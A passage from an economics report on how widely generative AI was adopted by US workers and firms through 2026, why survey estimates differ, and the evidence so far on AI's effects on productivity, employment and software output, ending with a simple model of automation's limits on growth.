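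The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 that asks about AI use at work. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024, dipped to 31 percent at the end of that year and has risen every quarter since. The question sets no minimum, so someone who uses AI once a month can answer yes. Poleg's *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It* reports that nearly four in ten had used it for work in the past week.

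Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI in their work, up from 21 percent in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Bick and his co-authors found a somewhat lower share that quarter, 43 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* says that Gallup's total includes people who used AI in any form over a year, which probably explains some of the difference.

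### Why the estimates for firms differ

Esposito and Zhang report that 24 percent of American businesses with employees were using AI in October 2026, according to a survey the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, measures the share of its customers that pay for AI. That share was 55.9 percent in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, and 56.8 percent in October, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organisation regularly used AI.

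| Measure | Share using AI | Whose use it covers | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 24 percent (October 2026) | US businesses with employees, each counted equally | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Ramp | 56.8 percent (October 2026) | Ramp's US business customers | A payment for an AI product that month |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78 percent (November 2025) | US firms, weighted by number of employees | Use reported by a senior executive |
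| McKinsey | Nearly nine in ten (May to June 2026) | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function |

Some of the gap comes from the samples. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, which can answer yes even if only one team uses AI. Ramp's customers have all chosen a financial technology company to manage their spending, so they may also be quicker than average to buy software. But Ramp's data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026), so some customers it counts as non-users do use AI.

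Estimates of AI use also depend on how firms are weighted. About 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with at least 250 employ 56 percent of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the Federal Reserve staff note that compared surveys from late 2025. Small firms therefore dominate any estimate that counts every firm equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

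That is still far below the 78 percent in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which also weights firms by employment. Weighting the Census data by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 percent, though Allen considers differences in samples and units of analysis the most important reason for the gap between surveys. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. Senior executives may know more about their firm's AI use, or feel pressure to report some. Census respondents may think the question is only about substantial use, and about a tenth say they don't know.

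A survey of workers suggests that the Census figure misses some AI use. In the November 2025 survey by Bick and his co-authors, 35 percent of workers said they had used generative AI for work in the previous week. That is more than the 32 percent who worked at firms reporting any AI use to the Census Bureau, even though many employees of those firms don't use it. Part of the mismatch arises because only the workers' survey covers government staff and self-employed people without employees. Some employees may also use chatbots without their manager's knowledge. The Census figure is therefore probably closer to the share of firms that treat AI as part of the business than to the share where somebody uses it.

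Payment data can also be cumulative. JPMorganChase calls a small business an "adopter" if it has ever paid for AI and a "user" if it is paying in the period measured. The number of adopters can't fall even if many businesses cancel their subscriptions.

### What the Census Bureau asks

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably say no. The bureau then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". Ten percent of firms said yes to the old question in October 2025, and 17 percent said yes when the new one was first asked.

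Multiplying all the old figures by the same number would not remove the effect of the new wording, because reported use rose by different proportions in different sectors. Allen's figures imply that it rose from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services, an increase of about half, and from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing, where it well over doubled. These increases combine the effect of the wording with any real growth during the changeover.

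*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes another change to the question, made on 19 October 2026. To comply with an executive order, the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and gives new examples such as marketing, coding and pricing. A shop owner who uses a chatbot might answer no because they don't think of it as superintelligence, while the new examples might remind someone else of a use they had forgotten. The question about AI in any business function therefore produced less than a year of comparable results.

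The last survey to use the old term showed large differences by size. Willison calculated the figures below from the bureau's data by averaging six successive surveys.

| Number of employees | Share of firms using AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7 percent |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5 percent |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9 percent |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8 percent |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1 percent |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1 percent |
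| 1 to 4 | 23.3 percent |

Large firms would report more use even if AI were equally common in every department of every firm. If each department independently had a 10 percent chance of using AI, a firm with one department would have a 10 percent chance of answering yes, and a firm with five would have a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41). But the smallest firms report slightly more use than those with 5 to 19 employees, possibly because many of them are young, and other research finds that young firms are active users of AI.

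### The apparent stall of 2025

In 2025 several reports suggested that firms had stopped adopting AI. In June, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that growth in adoption among Ramp's customers was flattening after ten months. In September the investment company Apollo published a chart of Census data showing that AI use at the largest firms had fallen from about 14 to 12 percent. In November an Economist article, republished in Mint as *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, estimated from Census data that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent.

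On 19 November, Ramp published *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), after the share of its customers paying for AI rose 0.9 points to 44.8 percent. Three weeks later, on 10 December, it published *Business AI adoption flatlines*, because the share was 45 percent the next month.

Meanwhile, the share of workers using AI for their job rose from 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 40.7 percent in the fourth, the largest quarterly increase that Bick and his co-authors have recorded. Adoption by firms soon rose too. Ramp's *Winter 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) said adoption had "spiked across all sectors", and by October 2026 the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI was almost 12 percentage points higher than during the supposed stall. The Census figure for all firms rose from 17 to 24 percent with the survey question worded the same way.

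The fall at large firms may have been mostly noise. The Census Bureau receives about 20,000 responses to each survey, and only about 440 of them (2.2 percent) come from firms with at least 250 employees. If those firms were a simple random sample, a result of 12 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Averaging six surveys, as Apollo did, would cut the margin to just over 1 point. Weighting by employment makes the national figure less stable, because it gives those 440 responses more than half of the total weight.

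Ramp's monthly changes are also small compared with its revisions. TechInformed reported that 56 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI in July 2026, but the monthly gains Ramp later published imply a July figure of about 55 percent. That difference of roughly one percentage point is larger than the gain in either August or September.

The flat month in Ramp's data could still have been a real pause. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, did not conclude at the time that a bubble was bursting, and wrote that another surge would require better models or better ways of using them. In autumn 2026, after monthly gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points, Ramp again suggested that adoption was near the top of its S-curve, but October's gain was a full point. Growth in the number of paying firms has to slow eventually, but what happened in 2025 suggests that two or three months of data are too few to identify the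 turning point.

### How much do people use AI?

US workers used generative AI for about 4.1 percent of all work hours in November 2024, 5.2 percent in early 2026 and 6.3 percent in the second quarter. Dividing the latest figure by the 45.2 percent of workers who use AI suggests that the average user uses it for about 14 percent of their work hours, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation for late 2024 gives 13 percent, so most of the growth seems to have come from new users rather than heavier use by the average user. But the average could hide heavier use by experienced users if newcomers use AI only a little.

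Figures for single occupations are too unstable to show such changes. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* reports that AI assisted 3.2 percent of scientists' work hours in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7 percent two quarters later and 10.1 percent the quarter after. Assisted hours also differ from hours saved, which workers estimated at 2.2 percent of all work hours in early 2026, according to the same researchers' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

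Daily use is still uncommon. Allen reports that 12 percent of workers used generative AI for their job every day in November 2025. Gallup found that 13 percent used AI of any kind daily in February 2026, up from 8 percent in mid-2025. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, 35 percent of executives used AI for up to an hour a week and 29 percent used it for one to five hours.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they used AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but no task has a usage rate above 70 percent. Fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a usage rate of at least 50 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's column of the same name (2026).

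People who do very similar work and could use the same AI often differ in whether they use it. This is a problem for Patel's argument that firms are slow to use AI because it can't yet do the work, since a missing ability should hold back everyone doing a task. The argument could still hold if the task descriptions are so broad that they cover easy and hard versions of the same work. But Bick and colleagues also found that people who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, which suggests that learning takes time. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers' ratings of its abilities would predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers with more freedom in how they do their jobs often use it more than predicted.

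Spending varies even more than use. In October 2026 the median firm in Kharazian's data spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI. Firms in the top 10 percent spent $801, and the median among the top 1 percent was about $10,200. The top 1 percent make 80 percent of the payments from Ramp's customers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, though customer support's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Spending is an imperfect guide to use, because the average price of AI output fell by 21 percent in the latest month.

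### What happens after a firm buys AI

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large customers. All five researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, but they had usage records that nobody outside the company could see. They measured use in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces.

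Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had bought the product by June 2025. For every 100 units of output at the start, these organisations added 300 of the 600 extra units, so they accounted for about half of the growth.

This can be consistent with the survey of work hours, which shows much slower deepening. An organisation's output rises when more of its staff use ChatGPT or when the model writes longer answers, and neither necessarily raises the number of hours the average user works with AI's help. Staff may also have moved from personal accounts to the company's.

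AI use began growing faster in early 2026 in all groups of firms, from those that bought it in early 2024 to those that bought it in 2025. If use had deepened only because each firm slowly learned what to do with AI, the groups should have sped up at different times. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected customers broadly. Better models or new features are obvious candidates, which would fit the rapid view that firms use more AI once it can do more.

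Other results fit the gradual view better. Among US public companies, the median buyer of ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-buyer. Buyers had also tended to invest more in their organisation and in research beforehand, as expected if AI depends on complementary investment. Larger firms were more likely to buy it but used it less per employee. Within firms, trainees and other early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user, while executives sent fewer. So the heaviest users are often not in a position to reorganise the firm around AI.

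### Differences between industries and countries

In late 2025, about a third of US professional services firms and 30 percent of financial firms used AI, compared with about 12 percent of manufacturers. More than 60 percent of workers in professional services and finance used generative AI, while about 40 percent of manufacturing workers did. Among Ramp's customers, information companies such as software firms and publishers have the highest rate of AI use, and hotels and restaurants have the lowest of the industries listed. The FRED Blog concludes from Ramp's data that a firm's industry affects its AI use much more than its size does.

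Measures that give different levels of AI use can still show the same groups using it more. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared a 2024 survey of European workers with the share of firms using AI, across 303 combinations of country and industry. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

AI use differs more between countries than between most industries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Nearly everyone with a phone and a connection can open a free chatbot, so low use in those regions must partly reflect a lack of devices, mobile data, electricity, or services that suit local languages and needs.

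### Has AI spread faster than the computer and the internet?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Bengio and colleagues also say it has spread faster than the computer.

An early study by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for the personal computer within three years. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this comparison ignored how many hours people used each technology and how much more a computer cost.

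IBM's first personal computer cost $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money, while anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free. A low price is a reason for a technology to spread faster, so the objection doesn't make the headline false. It does change what we can conclude from the headline, because someone who opens a free chatbot may only be curious, while a family that bought a computer in 1981 must have expected a lot from it.

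More than half of Ramp's customers now pay for AI, which partly answers the objection that firms risk much less money on AI than they did on early computers. But the median firm spends only $16.32 per employee each month, or less than $200 a year, which is still far less than the price of an early computer. The objection no longer applies to the top 1 percent of firms, which spend more per employee each month than that computer cost, even after adjusting for inflation.

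The objection about intensity is harder to answer, because there is no matching record of how many hours people spent on computers at work in the early 1980s, but we can make a rough comparison. A quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984. If they used it for more than a quarter of their hours, computers were already involved in a larger share of work than AI is at the same age, counting from GPT-2. A typist with a word processor or an airline booking clerk would have used one for more than a quarter of the week.

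AI appears to have spread faster than the internet in Stanford's figure partly because Stanford starts counting at the mass-market launch, more than three years after GPT-2. Esposito and Zhang start from GPT-2 and find that the two spread at about the same pace, both at home and at work.

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) calls the pattern so far "totally normal": early users show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is clearly useful. That describes how people adopt AI more than how fast, so adoption can follow the usual pattern and still be unusually quick. AI has reached people much faster than the personal computer did, but the available figures don't show that it has taken on a larger share of their work than the computer had the same number of years after its introduction.

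## Has AI use changed productivity and employment yet?

AI speeds up many individual tasks, but by late 2026 researchers had found only small effects on firms' output and on total employment. One reason is that people use AI in only about 6 percent of US work hours. Another is that finished work also depends on steps that AI has sped up much less. Software engineering is the clearest test of AI's effects, because AI is most capable there and workers have adopted it fastest.

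### Experiments on single tasks

The best-known trial of AI at work found that it slowed people down. METR ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source software developers. *Not So Fast*, from Second Thoughts, explains that the developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19 percent longer than the others, after adjusting for the estimates, but the developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

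The slowdown finding is now out of date because models have improved a great deal since the trial. The trial also covered only people working on mature projects. The developers' misjudgement still matters because much of the evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR's February 2026 update estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Neither result is clearly different from zero, because the plausible range runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

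METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing tasks were probably those that AI speeds up most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger. But developers' reluctance to give up AI is weaker evidence of a gain than it seems, because the developers in the first trial liked a tool that was slowing them down.

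METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but this eightfold speedup adds little value if nobody needed the chart.

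Even the answers about value are probably too high. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown. Seven people claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudge this, reported the smallest gains of any group.

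METR used a language model to estimate, from January 2026 transcripts, how much longer seven of its staff would have taken to do the same tasks without Anthropic's Claude Code. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long. They cover only tasks for which the staff chose to use AI, so their whole jobs did not speed up by as much.

Outside software, AI has usually produced moderate gains on particular tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts most published estimates at 15 to 50 percent, based on studies of work such as customer support, law, consulting and writing. Most of those studies tested chatbots and other early tools, so they provide little evidence about agents that can work alone for hours.

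### What firms report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years.

The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, but not a transformation. On average, they forecast that AI would raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent, less than half a percentage point a year, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Anyone who expects much more capable AI will think the executives are underestimating what they will be able to buy, so their forecasts are weak evidence against the rapid view. Their reports about the past are more useful, though executives can count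 dismissals more easily than the people their firms would have hired without AI.

AI can also take over tasks without removing jobs. In the winter of 2023–24, Census Bureau economists surveyed American firms that used AI. About 27 percent said it had replaced some tasks that workers used to do, but only about 5 percent said it had changed how many people they employed. A later survey by the New York Fed found a similar pattern. Michael Barr, a senior official at the US Federal Reserve, reports in *What will AI mean for the labour market?* that some firms using AI planned to hire less or had made limited layoffs, but far more planned to retrain their staff.

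Public announcements suggest more dramatic changes. In their June 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had made them because of AI they had put to use. In another survey, 59 percent of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people received that explanation better than one about financial trouble.

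Employers in New York have attributed almost no layoffs to AI in official filings. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers giving notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one had, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. But companies may credit AI in press releases to impress investors and still avoid naming it as a cause of layoffs on a government form. Their announcements probably overstate the number of jobs lost to AI, and the filings may understate it.

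### Workers and whole economies

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their earnings and hours, which don't depend on workers' impressions. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but little of that saving translated into higher pay.

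This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not change the jobs of workers who used them. It doesn't cover the agents of 2025 and 2026. Comparing users with non-users also can't show harm to people who never got a job, such as graduates a firm decided not to hire.

Barr describes a study of US payroll records in which employment fell among early-career workers in jobs that AI can do much of, such as software development and customer service. It fell relative to employment among experienced workers in the same occupations and young workers in other fields. That makes a slump in the whole occupation an unlikely explanation, but the fall might also have happened because firms that hired too many people during the pandemic cut junior posts first. Early in 2026, Barr judged that the evidence as a whole looked more like gradual adoption than a "jobless boom", but accepted that this could change.

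Esposito and Zhang looked for effects across all jobs, using data on how many jobs US employers created and cut up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries more exposed to language models did no better or worse than others. They point out that either slow adoption or no effect at all would produce this result. In their model, a sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent, because firms and new products have time to expand. A dip that small would be nearly impossible to see in the statistics. The absence of a large dip shows that rapid displacement hasn't happened yet, which few people on either side dispute.

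Call centre jobs are one of the clearest candidates for displacement by AI. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the industry employed 5.3 percent fewer people than at its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

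The timing of the fall in call centre employment fits AI, but better self-service websites or weaker demand could also explain it. The industry isn't shrinking everywhere. The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* in The Straits Times (November 2026). The global fall has also been slow. At the average pace since the peak, call centre employment would take about 35 years to halve, though the pace could quicken as firms replace older chatbots with AI agents.

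National figures are harder still to connect with AI. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, helped by business investment in the AI build-out, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI inside them helps anyone get more done. Output per hour is a better measure of AI's usefulness. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that it had risen 2.1 percent from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

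A rough calculation suggests why AI's effect is hard to see in that number. If AI makes people 50 percent faster during the 6 percent of hours in which they use it, they do 9 hours' worth of work in those 6 hours of every 100, and total output rises by about 3 percent. Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared, that gain is less than one percentage point a year, and US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next. Firms may also be spending time on reorganisation that the statistics don't measure, as the productivity J-curve predicts.

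Workers' share of national income has fallen to a record low. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Replacing workers with AI would lower the share, but so would high profits at companies that make chips and run data centres, even if their customers replaced nobody. The share was already well below its 1970 level before ChatGPT existed, so part of the decline has older causes.

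### More code, but not much more software

In a June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use software engineering to argue that AI won't cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability. Of their three layers, deciding includes specifying what software to build, executing is designing and writing the program, and delivering includes testing it, fitting it into the customer's systems and maintaining it. AI has mainly sped up executing, and people still have to understand the program and the business to decide and deliver.

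Even before AI coding tools, many engineers spent less than half their working time writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that found estimates of coding time ranging from 9 to 61 percent of the working day.

Demirer and colleagues tested to what extent faster coding leads to more software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

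| What they counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Releases are an imperfect measure of output. A team that publishes a new version every month may keep doing so but put twice as much into each one. Still, Demirer and colleagues found a similar shortfall in app use. The number of new apps grew in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but use of new apps did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also don't cover programs that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

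Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern as a weak link, meaning that human stages limit the output of the whole chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Elasticity here measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and zero would mean not at all. Suppose that finished software, Y, depends equally on code, C, and human effort, H, both of which start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

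Y = (½C^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and so does an unlimited amount. In the full model, which links several such stages, more code also adds almost nothing beyond a certain point unless AI takes over some of the human effort.

The 17-fold rise in code also suggests that people give each line much less attention than before. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explains why. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and every line still needed as much other work, instant coding could at most double the amount of code. Engineers who produce far more than that must be spending less time on each line or writing a lot of code they never use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one set of records from volunteers in which developers saved only 44 percent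 of the code that agents wrote.

The gains look smaller inside companies. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 software firms with over 700,000 employees between 2021 and March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). After firms introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, but the number of finished features did not change significantly. That rise is far smaller than the one on GitHub, probably in part because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, where some people hardly use agents.

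The delay had moved to code review, in which other engineers check a change before it goes into the product. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a change to accepting it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction almost doubled, and firms moved more of their staff into reviewing. This is direct evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's account, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms could get large gains from present AI just by buying it.

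Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment at these firms. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined layoffs that companies had blamed on AI and found other explanations. The payments company Block, for instance, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 after more than tripling its workforce during the pandemic. Snap cut about 1,000 in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings.

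Employment of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but Federal Reserve economists estimate that it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring, partly because the estimate leaves out engineers who now work for themselves. But if the gap lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer jobs than otherwise, even without mass layoffs. The finding is evidence against sudden replacement, but it is consistent with employers steadily using AI instead of hiring new engineers.

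Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to grow enough to make up for the work AI takes over. People want more software as it gets cheaper, and US programming jobs grew from almost none in 1950 to millions today even as programming kept getting easier. However, jobs that consist mainly of carrying out other people's plans have already been shrinking. US statistics count programmers, who mostly write code to other people's specifications, separately from software developers, who also help decide what to build, and the number of programmers has fallen.

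### Could AI take over deciding and delivering too?

National productivity figures and layoff counts can't yet separate the rapid from the gradual view, because both allow for small effects while AI does little of the economy's work. The views differ on what should happen to deciding and delivering as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing both, partly for accountability and partly because once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can have it made cheaply, so people move on to harder decisions. In their interview, Mounk and Narayanan discussed the possibility that agents able to choose worthwhile problems and test code reliably will arrive within three to ten years. On the rapid view, deciding and delivering would then shrink as the middle layer has.

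Some very large software projects have moved quickly with AI when little was left to decide. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer did most of this work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

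Rewriting a program is almost entirely execution, because the old program already defines what the new one should do and engineers can run the same tests on both. The speed of these projects is therefore consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's three layers, and firms can't expect the same speed when they build a product that nobody has designed yet.

But the Bun rewrite also gives reason to doubt that the delivering layer is fixed. One engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day, to read the whole program in 11 days, so automated tests and the AI must have done most of the checking. The engineer remained responsible for the result without inspecting all of it, which shows that a person can stay accountable while the hours spent on delivery fall sharply. That will be harder where good tests don't exist, as in much old business software, or where mistakes are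 serious and slow to show up.

In Chen and Stratton's data, four fifths of ordinary firms had some system for AI code review by March 2026, but AI took part in reviewing only 10.8 percent of changes. Chen and Stratton think much of the bottleneck could disappear if AI wrote better code that needed less review, but they had seen no sign of this. The GitHub data are also discouraging, because agents working alone seem to have added commits but hardly any releases. Releases rose by about 10 percent with autocomplete and 20 percent with agents that work alongside developers, and these account for nearly the whole increase.

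AI companies have stronger models than other firms and more practice using them, so changes should appear there first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents could complete alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Monitoring is a kind of checking and writing code is execution, so AI doesn't always master execution first. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

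The largest measured effect on a whole organisation was at Anthropic, which let METR examine its data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone raised the pace by about 70 percent. By comparison, if deciding, executing and delivering each made up a third of the work, making execution instant would raise output by only 50 percent.

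That comparison is suggestive at best. METR thinks the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that the details could help others go faster.

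The gap between individual and collective gains persists even at Anthropic. In informal polls, staff with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, and the company as a whole sped up only about twofold. That is still far more acceleration within a year than the gradual view implies for most organisations. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Unlike a bank or a hospital, Anthropic builds the tools it uses, needs no outside permission to use them on its own research, and employs people who know them better than almost anyone.

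## How quickly could automation raise economic output?

Anthropic as a whole sped up far less than its staff thought they had individually, and the same can happen to an economy. A restaurant has to cook meals, serve them and wash up. If the waiters are already busy, a machine that cooks instantly won't let the restaurant feed more customers, because serving is the weak link. AI can spread to most tasks without multiplying output if a few weak links remain.

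### The simplest case

Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and divides its workers evenly among them. Machines then take over a share s of the tasks and do them without limit, at no cost. If the displaced workers stay idle, output doesn't rise at all, because people do the remaining tasks at the same rate as before. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, and output rises by the same factor:

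output after ÷ output before = 1 / (1 − s)

Automating half of all tasks at most doubles output, and automating 90 percent raises it at most tenfold. Going from 90 to 99 percent raises that limit another tenfold, so automating the last tasks can add far more output than automating the first.

The formula limits how much output can rise, but not how fast. If automating half the tasks takes five years, output doubles in that time, growing about 15 percent a year. If it takes 30 years, output grows only 2.3 percent a year, which would look like an ordinary rate.

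Fixed proportions are too strict an assumption for most of the economy. The restaurant could switch to takeaway meals, which need as much cooking but less serving. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility and is 0 when proportions are fixed. The equations in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) imply that 1/(1 − s) has to be raised to the power 1/(1 − σ) if the displaced workers move to other tasks, and to the power σ/(1 − σ) if they don't.

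| Share automated | Do displaced workers move? | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Yes | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 50 percent | No | No gain | 1.3 times | 2 times |
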